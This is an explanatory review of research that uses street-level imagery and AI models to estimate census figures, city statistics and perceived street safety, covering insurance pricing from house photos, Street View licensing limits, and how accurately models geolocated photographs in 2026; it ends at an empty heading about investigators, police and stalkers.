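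Some of the precinct results are less impressive than they look. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, which Gebru and colleagues report as 97% accuracy. But only two of the 60 were Democratic, so guessing "Republican" every time would also have got 58 right. In Birmingham, Alabama, the model got 83% right. Gebru and colleagues describe the city as 23% Republican, and if that refers to its precincts, always guessing "Democratic" would have scored about 77%. The correlations across 165 cities are better evidence, because guessing the same value for every city could not produce them.

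The method could more realistically supplement surveys than replace them, by using data from surveyed places to estimate figures for places not yet surveyed. The model learns from survey data what a Honda or a pickup implies about a neighbourhood, and those links change as fashions, prices and engines do. Without new surveys, nobody could tell when the old weights had stopped working. *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), an earlier paper from the same project, suggested that the method might end up "augmenting or supplanting" surveys, but Gebru and colleagues later described it as complementing them.

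### What the look of a street predicts

In 2023, Fan and colleagues asked more broadly which of a city's statistics they could predict from the look of its streets. They used 27 million Street View images from seven American metropolitan areas, including New York, Los Angeles and Miami. Their segmentation model could recognise 150 kinds of thing, and they merged 38 of these into 13 features, such as trees, sky, pavement, vehicles and building fronts. They estimated 18 statistics on travel, poverty, crime and health from the share of pixels each feature filled, fitting a model on 80% of the areas in each region and testing it on the other 20%.

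| Statistic | Best R² on the held-out areas |
|---|---|
| People who drive to work alone | 87% |
| People who commute by public transport | 82% |
| People who get no physical activity | 68% |
| Violent crimes | 64% |
| People with incomes below twice the poverty line | 62% |
| People with poor mental health | 62% |
| People with diabetes | 59% |
| People with cancer | 48% |

It makes sense that street pictures predict travel habits better than cancer rates. A wide road with parked cars and hardly any pavement gives people a reason to drive, whereas cancer depends heavily on age, which a street doesn't show. Models that used only an area's location and population density and its residents' age and race predicted cancer and diabetes better than the pictures did, but the pictures did as well or better on travel, poverty and crime. Adding the pictures to those basic facts raised the R² by 5%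 to 25%, with the largest gains for walking and cycling to work, physical inactivity and violent crime.

The researchers also compared the pictures with a list of each area's shops, schools, restaurants and other places, a common source in urban research. The pictures gave the better fit in 110 of 124 comparisons at block-group level. This is useful for a city that lacks good data on how people travel.

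The health results are harder to interpret. A project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated the neighbourhood figures by combining a national telephone survey with each neighbourhood's demographic make-up, so age and race unsurprisingly predict them well. Predictions from the pictures may partly reproduce another model's output.

### What vision-language models add

Fan's segmentation model could recognise only what its developers had trained it to recognise. A vision-language model takes both images and text, and has learned from so many captioned pictures that it can often find something new without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. *Semantic4Safety* (2025) applies zero-shot segmentation to street images to study road safety.

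*From Street View to Visual Network* (Fan, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to map where people can see a landmark from. Planners usually calculate this from a 3D model of the city, but many cities lack a good one, and simple ones leave out trees and billboards. The researchers took Street View positions within about three kilometres of a building such as the Shard, London's tallest, and calculated where in each panorama it should appear. They zoomed in on its upper half, which other buildings are less likely to block, and used the AI model to look for anything resembling a reference photograph. Searching with a photograph worked better than with the landmark's name.

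Across six landmarks, the method was right 87% of the time. Its precision was 68%, so about one in three reported sightings was false. Accuracy was probably higher than precision because most streets have no view of the landmark, which makes many of the correct answers easy. A planner could use the results to decide where to send someone to look, but not to settle a dispute about a protected view.

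Vision-language models mainly change the labelling step. A researcher with a new question no longer has to collect and label thousands of examples, but she still has to choose the points, combine the pictures by area and check the results against something other than the pictures. The landmark study is no evidence that these models estimate income or illness better than Gebru's or Fan's methods, because finding a tower in a photograph is quite a different task.

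### Where the estimates break down

A correlation between areas is weak evidence about any one person. For example, one precinct of 1,000 voters might have 300 pickup drivers and vote 65% Republican, while another of the same size has 100 pickup drivers and votes 40% Republican. Within each precinct, pickup drivers could still vote Republican at the same rate as their neighbours. In that case, once you knew which precinct somebody lived in, knowing what they drive would not help you predict their vote.

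The results get weaker as the areas get smaller. Gebru's correlation for votes fell from 0.73 for cities to 0.57 for precincts, and Fan and colleagues' models fitted tracts better than block groups. Larger areas average out the differences between households, so these models would probably do much worse when applied to individuals.

How researchers choose test areas also affects the score. Gebru and colleagues held out whole counties, so the model was tested on places that were not in its training data. Fan and colleagues picked test areas at random within each region, so a test area usually had neighbours in the training data. They also gave the model the average features of each area's immediate neighbours. Adjoining areas tend to be alike, so the model may have been inferring results for test areas from their neighbours. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each city into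 two-kilometre squares and holding out whole squares.

Gebru and colleagues looked forward to demographic estimates "in close to real time", but an estimate can't be newer than the camera car's last visit. Li and colleagues note that some districts get new pictures every few years while others wait much longer, which is a particular problem in fast-changing cities. Even a new picture shows only one moment, so the cars on a street on a weekday morning may belong to people who work there, while the residents' cars are at the office or in a garage. Repeated pictures of the same places would help, and *Capturing urban activities and environment across time scales* applies object detection and time-series analysis to 6.8 million images of Accra, Ghana.

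Coverage is uneven within cities as well as between countries. In Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila, Li and colleagues found usable Street View imagery for only 13 to 31% of the road network. Commercial camera cars favour main roads, so minor streets and suburbs are often missing. Fan and colleagues warn that their American data may leave out private and very wealthy areas. The data can therefore miss both rich people who live on private roads and people whose streets the cars skipped. In Germany, blurred buildings are missing as well.

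Li and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with satellite data and maps. They trained a model to predict from these how a street-level model would score each street for qualities such as greenness and walkability. It accounted for a median of 76% of the variation in scores between held-out road segments, and could then cover every road in the four cities. But the street-level model had learned its scores from 331 people rating pictures of Amsterdam. The results show that satellite data and maps can replace the pictures, but not whether people in Jakarta would agree with the scores.

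A model trained in one city may not work in another. Gebru's model worked in other American cities, but its categories cover only cars sold in the United States, and owning a pickup means something different in Thailand, where pickups are very common. Fan and colleagues fitted a separate model for each region and got similar results everywhere. Their method therefore seems to work wherever there is local survey data, but they didn't test whether a model made for Boston works in Miami.

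Vision-language models are trained on pictures from around the world, which may make them less tied to one place, but they know some places better than others. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models from 2024 could name the city in Street View pictures. The models averaged 49% accuracy on pictures from wealthy cities and 42% on pictures from other cities. The gap between cities of more than ten million people and smaller ones was wider, at 52% against 39%. Newer models are far stronger, but a researcher who uses one to measure a small city in Africa would be wise to check its accuracy there first.

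### A house front and an insurance price

Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019), in *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk*, used data on individual people from a random sample of 20,000 motor policies that a Polish insurer gave them, covering 2012 to 2015. The data included each client's address, the number of claims for damage to other people's property, and the number of claims predicted by the insurer's own model. That model already used facts about the driver and the car, past claims, and a zone based on the postcode.

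Human raters looked up each address in Street View and in Google's satellite images and noted the type, age and condition of the house, the type and building density of the neighbourhood, and how wealthy the residents seemed. They also recorded whether the Street View picture was good, bad or missing. When they rated the same 500 addresses, they agreed fairly well on the type of house but poorly on the residents' wealth.

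Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński then tested whether these notes explained any of the claims that the insurer's model had failed to predict. Five of the seven variables did, while building density and the guess about wealth made no significant difference. The researchers measured the gain with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a model is better at ranking clients from low to high risk. The five house variables raised it from 38.2% to 40.1% on average. The insurer's existing client data had raised it by about eight points, so the house variables added roughly a quarter as much.

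The finding is less certain than this comparison suggests. Claims are rare, about five per hundred policies a year, so each test group of about 4,000 clients would have had around 200 claims if everyone had been insured for a full year. With so few claims, even the simplest model's score ranged from 20% to 38% across random draws. The house variables improved the ranking in 18 of 20 draws, but all the draws came from the same clients. The researchers also reduced each variable to two categories, for instance by merging several kinds of neighbourhood, and choosing where to split the categories gives a weak effect more chances to look real. An insurer with millions of policies could easily test whether the effect holds.

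If an insurer judges a client by a picture of her house, blurring would not protect her. Blurring hides who is in a picture, but the insurer already has her name and address and only wants to know what her house looks like. She could ask for the house to be blurred, but the raters also used satellite images, which would still show the neighbourhood. The insurer could also buy pictures from another company or send somebody with a camera. The blur might even count against her, because an insurer could treat a blurred house as one more category. Whether Street View had a good picture of the address was already one of the five variables that predicted claims.

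The insurer has a case for looking at houses, because it already judges people by their neighbours when it sorts them into zones. The study shows very different houses in the same postcode whose residents the old model rated equally risky. A careful driver in a district with many accidents might pay less if the insurer looked at her house. But a house doesn't cause accidents, and she can't lower her premium by driving better if the price depends on the state of her roof. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński warn that a house may also be a proxy for ethnicity, religion or social status, which the law in some places forbids insurers to use. They add that a client who lets a company store her address hasn't necessarily agreed to let it store information about how her house looks.

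When an insurer sets a price using information about a house that any passer-by can see, Nissenbaum's theory would still count this as a change in who receives the information and on what terms. A remedy would have to apply to the insurer's decision, for example by banning the use of such data in pricing or by making the insurer disclose it. Google has a similar rule for a different product, a service that counts the shops and other places in an area. In April 2026 its terms barred customers from using the service for decisions about a person's housing, employment, credit or insurance.

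### Who may analyse the pictures

Google's own rules for Street View are broader and forbid nearly everything described in this section. Its guidelines prohibit "using applications to analyze and extract information from the Street View imagery", creating data from the pictures, and downloading them for use elsewhere. These limits apply to academic and nonprofit projects as well as commercial ones. Separate terms have applied to new projects by customers in the European Economic Area since July 2025, and these also prohibit using Google's map content to train, test, validate or fine-tune AI models. Google trains its own generative models on Street View imagery.

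Google says it bans screenshots because, if a project embeds the picture from Google's service instead, any blur or removal a resident later requests will appear there too. This is a fair point, since a researcher who downloaded a city's pictures in 2019 still has a clear view of every house whose owner has asked for a blur since then.

Helbich, Danish and two colleagues, all at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, asked in *To use or not to use proprietary street view images* (2024) whether European researchers may use Street View pictures. They compared the steps of a typical study with Google's terms and with a 2019 EU copyright rule that lets research organisations mine texts and images to which they have "lawful access". They also discussed the question with the university's legal staff, but stress that they aren't lawyers.

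| Step | Google's terms | EU copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Download pictures for many points | Forbid bulk downloading and storing | Unclear whether this counts as lawful access |
| Crop them and put them in a database | Probably forbid it | Probably allows it, as a temporary copy |
| Label the contents with a model | Forbid it | Allows it if access was lawful and the purpose is research |
| Show the pictures to people in a survey | Forbid it, if this counts as resharing | Unclear |
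| Publish a data set | Forbid it | Probably doesn't cover the pictures; may cover the results alone |
| Train further models on the data set | Forbid it | Probably allows it for research, if access was lawful |

Most of the right-hand column depends on whether researchers who break Google's terms by downloading in bulk can still claim lawful access. No court had interpreted that rule when Helbich and colleagues wrote. In the United States, researchers might rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without consent, but that is also unsettled. Google's 2024 terms did not allow customers to "construct an index of tree locations within a city from Street View imagery", an example close to the green view index.

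Other researchers think they have complied with Google's terms. Huang and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that they obtained the pictures through Google's official interface, published only coordinates and overall statistics, and relied on "algorithmic methods" rather than external applications. The care about republishing is sensible, but the last distinction is hard to accept, since a vision-language model that reads a street picture is software that extracts information from it. They also correctly point out that earlier studies, naming Gebru's and Fan's, worked in the same way, but this shows that Google has tolerated the practice, not that it has permitted it. Gebru and colleagues collected their 50 million images with software that imitated a web browser. They also contrasted street scenes with large text collections, which researchers often cannot share because of privacy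 and copyright.

Helbich and colleagues ask authors to state how they obtained their pictures and on what legal ground, and ask Google to offer an academic licence. They don't accuse earlier researchers of misconduct. Some groups have negotiated private arrangements, but these favour well-connected universities, and other researchers can't check the results without permission to use the same pictures.

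They also urge researchers to switch to openly licensed imagery, such as Mapillary's or the pictures that Amsterdam and a few other cities take and publish themselves. The same Utrecht researchers used Mapillary for *A citizen science toolkit to collect human perceptions of urban environments* (2024), partly because some users could not get permission to work with Google's pictures. Ito and colleagues' software can download pictures from Mapillary, KartaView and Amsterdam's collection. But most tools still depend on Google, including nine of the twelve other packages that Ito and colleagues compare with their own.

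Open pictures take more work because volunteers use different cameras, point them in different directions and upload some dark or blurry shots. Researchers have to filter the collection before they can measure anything. Volunteers also choose their own routes, so their coverage has gaps in different places from Google's, but it includes some streets and cycle paths that camera cars never visit.

Open licences also remove a barrier that protects residents. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński name Mapillary among the collections that a company could use to judge its clients' houses, and an insurer that used it would not be bound by Google's terms. Those terms are a poor safeguard anyway, because Google decides when to enforce them and can change them or sell an exception. When anyone may reuse the pictures, only the law on what insurers, lenders and landlords may do with them can prevent such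 uses.

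## Can a model judge whether a street looks safe?

Whether a street looks safe is a matter of opinion, unlike the share of an image that shows trees, so researchers start by collecting opinions. They usually show volunteers two street images and ask which place looks safer, wealthier or livelier. A ranking method turns the choices into a perception score for each image. The researchers then train a model to predict the scores so that it can rate streets no volunteer has seen.

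### From votes to scores

The best-known collection of votes on which streets look safer comes from Place Pulse, an online game that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in 2011. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013), in *The Collaborative Image of The City*, used it to score 4,136 images of New York, Boston and the Austrian cities of Linz and Salzburg. Players saw two images without learning where they came from, and could pick either one or call them equal. Comparing two images is easier than rating each out of ten, and it avoids the problem that people may use the scale differently.

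The score starts with an image's win ratio, the share of its votes that it won. Images are paired at random, so some have weaker competition than others. To correct for this, the formula adds the average win ratio of the images that this image beat and subtracts the average loss ratio of the images that beat it. Adding 1 and multiplying by 10/3 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

Suppose three volunteers each vote once on a pair of streets chosen from Ash, Brook and Canal. Ash beats Brook, Ash beats Canal, and Brook beats Canal. Ash has a win ratio of 1. The streets it beat have win ratios of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, and no street has beaten it. Its score is (1 + 0.25 − 0 + 1) × 10/3, or 7.5. A fourth volunteer then compares Ash with Canal and picks Canal.

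| Street | Won–lost after three votes | Score | Won–lost after four votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2–0 | 7.5 | 2–1 | 4.7 |
| Brook | 1–1 | 5.0 | 1–1 | 5.0 |
| Canal | 0–2 | 2.5 | 1–2 | 5.3 |

One vote has reversed the order. Canal now comes first, although it lost two of its three votes, because it beat the strongest street and the formula gives that win a lot of weight. Such upsets matter less when there are more votes. Salesses and colleagues found that each image needs 22 to 32 votes for a different set of voters to produce much the same ranking.

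Later studies often use TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rank players of online games. Every image starts with the same estimated score and a wide margin of uncertainty. Each vote raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's and narrows the uncertainty of both. A surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one, but the changes shrink as votes add up. *Streetscore*, by Naik, Philipoom and colleagues, applied TrueSkill to the Place Pulse votes, and the scores settled after about 16 votes per image.

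### Teaching a model to vote

Streetscore, published in 2014, was an early attempt to score streets without the volunteers. Naik and colleagues fitted a model to predict the safety scores of 2,920 images of New York and Boston from their textures, shapes and colours. It accounted for 54% of the variation in scores on images left out of the fitting. High-scoring images typically showed suburban houses with neat lawns, and low-scoring ones showed empty streets, fences and industrial buildings. The model then scored about a million images, enough for detailed maps of 21 American cities.

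Nobody had voted on pictures of the other cities, so the researchers checked the scores against income. Across nine cities within 200 miles of New York, the correlation between average score and median family income was 0.81. The relationship did not hold in Arizona, California and Texas, and the researchers suggested using the model only within about 1,100 miles of New York. Income is an odd test of a safety score, because a poor city can look safe, and if the score simply followed income, a planner could use census data instead.

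In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) aimed for global coverage. Their data set, Place Pulse 2.0, has 110,988 Street View images from 56 cities in 28 countries and 1.17 million votes on six qualities, including safety, wealth and beauty. But it had fewer than eight safety votes per image, too few for TrueSkill. They therefore trained a neural network on the pairs themselves to predict which of two images people would pick as safer. To score an image, they had the network compare it with 30 others, then ran TrueSkill on those predictions instead of on people's votes.

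The network correctly predicted 73.5% of the held-out safety votes, compared with 50% for guessing. This may somewhat overstate its ability. Dubey and colleagues left out ties, which made up 13% of all votes and are presumably the closest calls. They also split the data at random by vote rather than by image, so the network had probably seen many of the test images during training, in other pairs. It mistakenly rated wooded highways as very safe, though few people would choose to walk along one.

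Later researchers have reused these votes. *Streetscape perception conditions the causal impacts of low-stress bicycle infrastructure* takes its perception scores from Place Pulse 2.0, whose pictures date from 2007 to 2012.

Scores can also show how a street changes over time. *Computer vision uncovers predictors of physical urban change* (Naik, Kominers and colleagues, 2017) compared 1.6 million images of Baltimore, Boston, Detroit, New York and Washington, matching views of the same spot from 2007 and 2014. It scored only the ground and buildings, because trees and sky vary with the season. When three graduate students in architecture and planning judged whether 150 of the places had got better or worse, they agreed with the model 74% of the time.

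Densely populated areas with many college graduates improved most, as did areas near the city centre or other attractive districts. Places that already looked good in 2007 also gained more. Even the lowest-scoring areas improved on average, which Naik and colleagues suspect reflects a good period for eastern American cities. Better cameras might also explain part of the rise, which occurred nearly everywhere.

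### Who voted, and whether residents agree

About 76% of the 2013 players said they were male and 21% female. Their median age was 28, and they came from 91 countries. Salesses and colleagues found that scores from men and women agreed about as well as scores from random halves of the players. The same was true for younger and older players, and for players inside and outside the United States. The researchers estimated that safety scores from two separate sets of voters would share 86% of their variation, compared with 56% for scores of how "unique" a place looked.

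This is the best evidence for the supporters' claim that the scores capture a real, shared impression. *Automatic Extraction of Urban Outdoor Perception from Geolocated Free-Texts* (2020) adds some support from outside the game. It compared Place Pulse with what people had written about places in Chicago, New York and London and found few differences between the maps, though it sorted opinions only into positive, neutral and negative.

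Salesses and colleagues didn't compare people who live on a street with people who don't, or rich participants with poor ones. Critics care most about these comparisons because they argue that the scores record outsiders' prejudice. A crowd of young men from many countries could agree closely with one another and still be wrong about how a place feels to its residents.

The 2016 data can't settle this either. Because the earlier test had found no bias, Dubey and colleagues didn't ask their 81,630 volunteers for their age or sex. They recruited some of them through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in subjects such as online games, architecture and urban planning. About 31% came from the United States and 22% from India. Twenty-two of the 56 cities pictured were in Europe and three in Africa.

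*Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align* (Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues, 2025) compared image ratings with residents' own reports in Helsinki, though for attractiveness rather than safety. Twenty-four people, mostly university students and staff, rated 1,967 images from 1 to 7, and a model learned to predict the ratings from the share of each image that showed vegetation, buildings, road and so on. Vegetation mattered nearly five times as much as any other feature. The researchers then checked the model against a city survey in which 852 residents had mapped good and bad places for walking.

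| Test | Places residents liked | Places residents disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the right side of the city's average | 67% | 77% |
| Score clearly on the right side (by one standard deviation) | 27% | 29% |

A score unrelated to residents' experience would pass the easy test about half the time and the strict one at most about one time in six. The model's scores therefore reflected some of residents' experience but missed much of it. They were least accurate where there was more noise, traffic and activity, which can't be heard or felt from a picture. For example, some busy transport hubs scored well although residents disliked them. Some of the mismatch may also be due to timing, because the images were taken between 2009 and 2017 and the survey was done in 2019.

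Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, was 0.94 out of 1 for the 24 Helsinki raters. Alpha describes how stable the group's average is, and it rises with the number of raters, so a high value doesn't mean that two people looking at the same street usually feel the same about it. With 24 raters, a correlation of only about 0.4 between any two people is enough to produce 0.94.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a safety model in Manchester and Huddersfield. A vision-language model describes each image, and a second program uses only that description to classify the street as low, neutral or high risk. The researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images from local people. Because these raters disagreed among themselves, even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of only 0.737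 with their ratings, and the tested model reached 0.262. A version that had done 44% better on the standard test did not match the local ratings any better.

That poor result may be due more to the training data than to the idea. The classifier learned from just 49 images with fear-of-crime ratings, which Parkinson and colleagues believe is the largest public set of its kind.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a study in Montreal in which 12 people from seven community organisations described 100 street scenes under 30 headings, from seating and lighting to overall impression. Half the scenes were photographs and half were computer-generated. Seven vision-language models did the same task, and their agreement with the people's majority view ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match.

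The models did better on visible features than on judgements, and better in categories where people agreed. The scores were low partly because each scene had at most three human raters, and sometimes only one. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably recognise more. But where people disagree about a street, there is no single right answer for a better model to find.

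The distance between raters and residents is greatest in the Southeast Asian maps by Li and colleagues, whose labels came from a model trained on Amsterdam ratings. Safety was the hardest of their five qualities to predict from satellite-derived data and maps. At individual points, their model accounted for 61% of the variation in safety scores, compared with 77% for greenness. In Jakarta it gave more high safety scores to a planned housing area than to a denser, informal one. Residents may disagree, and Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the model locally before using it where perceptions may differ.

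### Looking safe and being safe

Perceived safety is a reaction to a place at a particular moment. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes it from fear of crime, a more lasting trait that some people carry from place to place, and cites earlier work showing that perceived safety and crime rates often don't match.

Much of the interest in the link comes from the broken windows theory, which holds that visible disorder such as litter and graffiti encourages more serious crime. New York cited the theory to justify strict policing of minor offences. The evidence is disputed, partly because something else, such as a liquor store, could cause both the disorder and the crime.

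Salesses and colleagues tested their scores against homicides in New York zip codes from 2003 to 2011. A model using population, area, income and age explained 70% of the variation in homicides between zip codes. Adding the scores for safety and class raised this to 79%, so the look of an area helped explain some of the variation that the other figures didn't.

This doesn't show that a street that looks unsafe is dangerous. In the full model, a zip code's average safety score had no significant link with homicides once the researchers had separated out the pattern it shared with its surroundings. Homicides were linked instead to that wider pattern and to how much scores varied within the zip code. Once the model controlled for safety scores, areas that looked more upper-class had more homicides, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between appearance and danger.

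Salesses and colleagues say they are not claiming that appearance causes crime. But they argue that no missing factor, such as race or policing, explains the result, because the model's errors showed no geographical pattern. That conclusion seems too strong, because a missing factor closely correlated with income or appearance could distort the result without leaving such a pattern.

People's sense of danger also depends on things outside the picture. *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) cites surveys in which Americans overestimate violent crime, Republicans more than Democrats. It also cites research linking local crime news to feeling more at risk.

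Crime records also have gaps. Parkinson and colleagues point out that they show where people reported offences, and that they miss much of the violence against women and girls. A street may have few recorded crimes because victims there don't go to the police, so a perception score that disagrees with the crime map isn't always wrong.

Some researchers now use perceived safety to predict crime. *CrimeMind* (2025) describes a simulation of urban crime that uses safety scores from a vision-language model. The correlation between the model's scores and the average ratings of ten people rose from 0.42 to 0.79 after the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to match those ratings. Removing the scores made the simulation less accurate. This may be because offenders choose places by their appearance, but the scores may also just stand in for poverty. The rise in correlation also shows how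 much the scores depend on whose ratings the developers tune the model to.

### What a low score can do to a street

Supporters say the scores can be useful even if they don't predict crime, because fear changes behaviour whether or not it is justified. People who feel unsafe take longer routes, avoid certain streets or stay at home. A city that knows which streets feel unsafe could improve the lighting or clear a blocked view. Dubey and colleagues hoped their maps would help governments decide where to spend money on urban appearance.

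The effects differ between groups, though. *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* (2016) found that safer-looking parts of Rome and Milan were busier than their population and location would suggest, but the link was reversed for people under 30. A city that redesigned every street to raise its safety score might drive away some people who liked it as it was.

Parkinson and colleagues put their scores into a route planner for pedestrians. On journeys of three to six kilometres, the median route had 13% more low-risk street for a detour of under 3%. On walks of less than a kilometre, the planner changed almost nothing. This seems a modest benefit for a small detour, but the harm to the avoided streets could be larger. Passers-by are part of what makes a street feel safe, so an app that sends them elsewhere could make those streets feel as unsafe as their scores suggest.

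Mushkani's more serious worries are that street images can enable profiling, that perception labels may influence decisions about spending or enforcement, and that the labels can stigmatise places. He points to research on predictive policing, where software trained on police records sends officers back to areas where they have already recorded crime. The officers then record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. A perception score could start a similar cycle if police patrolled the streets that look unsafe and recorded more minor offences in them. This risk is plausible but has not been observed for street images, since the research he cites concerns crime records.

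Safety scores raise a different problem in lending, because how safe and how upper-class an image looked shared 69% of their variation in the 2013 votes. A lender that marked down applicants from unsafe-looking streets would therefore largely be marking them down for living somewhere that looks poor, and might make it harder for them to pay for the repairs that would raise the score. A city council could use the same map to direct more spending to those streets.

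Some safeguards take little effort. Parkinson and colleagues store each written description, so anyone can read what the program based its judgement on and object if the description is wrong. Mushkani wants developers to publish how much raters disagreed and to let the affected communities challenge the categories. Publishing the disagreement would prevent the common mistake of confusing a street that half the raters find frightening and half find pleasant with one that nobody has strong feelings about. The two can get the same middling score, but a planner should treat them quite differently.

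Residents can have pictures of their homes blurred, but it is harder to let them opt out of having their road scored. The model by Li and colleagues needs no street picture when it scores a road. It uses satellite-derived data and facts about the area such as population density, land use and brightness at night.

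## Can AI tell where any photograph was taken?

AI can't locate every photograph, but in tests in 2026 the best systems placed about half of ordinary photos within 25 kilometres of where they were taken, and about a fifth to a quarter within one kilometre. Researchers call this geolocation. A model trained on images of millions of streets, each tied to a map position, learns what places look like. It can then estimate where someone took a holiday photo or a picture from a bedroom window, even if the file contains no location data, so a street-level archive can affect people who don't appear in it.

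### Matching, sorting and reasoning

The oldest approach is to find similar pictures with known locations. In 2008 James Hays and Alexei Efros, then at Carnegie Mellon University, built Im2GPS, which compared a photo with six million others from the photo-sharing site Flickr and estimated where it was taken from the closest matches. Its estimates were within 200 kilometres of the true location for about 16% of test photos. Matching fails where nobody has taken pictures, and it can confuse places that look alike.

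Google's PlaNet (2016) treated locating a photo as a classification problem. Its developers divided the earth into about 26,000 cells, smaller where people take more photos, and trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a photo was taken in each cell. The network doesn't need to search a database, but it can't locate a photo more precisely than the size of a cell.

A Stanford team released PIGEON in 2023 and published it in 2024. It also chose a cell, but then refined its guess within that cell. The team trained it on Street View pictures from GeoGuessr, an online game that scores players on how close their guesses are to where a scene was photographed. PIGEON placed more than 40% of such scenes within 25 kilometres, and it won all six games against one of the best-known professional players.

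A vision-language model can work out where a photo was taken without a special database or a map of cells, by combining clues such as the language on a sign, the road markings and the plants with its general knowledge. This can go wrong when the clues point to a more famous place. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a photo of a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model placed it correctly, but two weaker models were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand.

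Street-level imagery improves the specialised systems only modestly. In *Pinpoint*, Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 4.1 million Flickr photos and 5.1 million openly licensed street-level images. It draws up a shortlist of possible locations, then scores each one partly by comparing the photo with street-level images taken nearby. On a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr photos, it placed 20.5% within a kilometre of their true location, or 18.2% without the comparison with nearby images. Leaving street-level images out of the training for the shortlist changed accuracy by two percentage points at most. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from photos that people post themselves, and such a system would still work, though less accurately, if every street-level archive were deleted.

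PlaNet placed 8.5% of the same Flickr photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, and a later model, a version of PIGEON trained on ordinary photos, placed 11.3%.

### Accuracy in 2026

Anthropic tested its models on 6,000 Flickr photos from several continents, without internet access or other tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres, meaning half its guesses were closer than that. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested cheaper models that could search the web. They used 525 outdoor photos, after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 kilometres and cost about 17 cents a photo.

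Both tests relied largely on pictures that had been online for years, so the models might have seen some of them in training. Anthropic checked this with photos newer than its models' training data and got similar results. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) avoided the problem by using 52 unpublished photos. Postma and Ramalho work for Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts and crimes using public images and data.

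| Photos | System | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 from Flickr | Pinpoint | 40 km | 20.5% | 47.4% |
| 6,000 from Flickr | Mythos Preview, no tools | 37 km | 23.7% | not given |
| 525 without landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash, with web search | 9 km | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| 52 never published | Best general models | not given | at least 10 photos (19%) | more than half |

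The photos differ from row to row, so the systems can't be ranked from the table, but the results are fairly consistent. They are also a large improvement on those from February 2025, when *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) reported median errors of under 300 kilometres for many of the models it tested on 1,602 Street View images.

Anthropic concludes that its best models are approaching superhuman ability to locate outdoor photos. It compares them with GeoGuessr's top players, whose median error was 151 kilometres. The comparison is suggestive, but the players and models saw different pictures. The players had the advantage of moving around the scene, while the models saw one still picture. However, the models were given social media photos, which may contain more clues than the roads the players saw.

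The median error also doesn't show how bad the worst guesses are. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 kilometres but an average error of 521 kilometres, because a minority of its guesses were wildly wrong. Someone who has only the model's answer can't easily tell whether it is one of these.

The way researchers score the guesses can hide a different weakness. The usual GeoGuessr formula gives 5,000 × e^(−d/1492.7) points for a guess that is d kilometres off:

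| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

A guess on the right street and a guess in the next town get nearly the same score. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which rewards cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50. They found no model came close to reliably identifying the exact spot.

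### Wealthy cities and the rest

The February 2025 study by Huang and colleagues found a gap between wealthy cities and others. The researchers asked four models to name the continent, country, city and street shown in 1,200 Street View images from 111 cities in 43 countries, repeating the test three times for each image. Half the images came from 60 of the world's most populous cities, with at most two cities per country. The other half came from the ten largest cities in each of six countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and the United States.

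The best model, GPT-4o, named the right city 53.8% of the time across both halves. The models almost never named the right street. On 100 of the images, university students named the right city 1.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best model. Most of the students said they were guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well skilled people would do.

Huang and colleagues counted a city as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires. The models were on average seven percentage points less accurate on the other cities, but the gap varied widely between models. The paper's abstract gives the figure for the weakest model, LLaVA, which was 12.5 points, while the gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 0.8. The gap between world regions was wider. On average, the models named 56.5% of cities correctly in a group made up mainly of Western countries, and 37.4% in Africa.

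Many errors came from guessing the most famous city. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 44% of the Nigerian images, although only 10% showed Lagos, and it never named the smaller cities of Nnewi and Uyo. Gemini answered "São Paulo" for 60% of the Brazilian images. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too few pictures of such places. Chuzhoy and colleagues similarly note that Flickr photos come disproportionately from densely populated, English-speaking areas.

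Someone in Uyo is harder for AI to locate from a photo than someone in Chicago, which protects their privacy. But investigators who document abuses in poorly photographed countries get less help from AI, and a model that defaults to the biggest city could place an event in the wrong location. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but they may still make more in some places than in others.

### Investigators, police and stalkers

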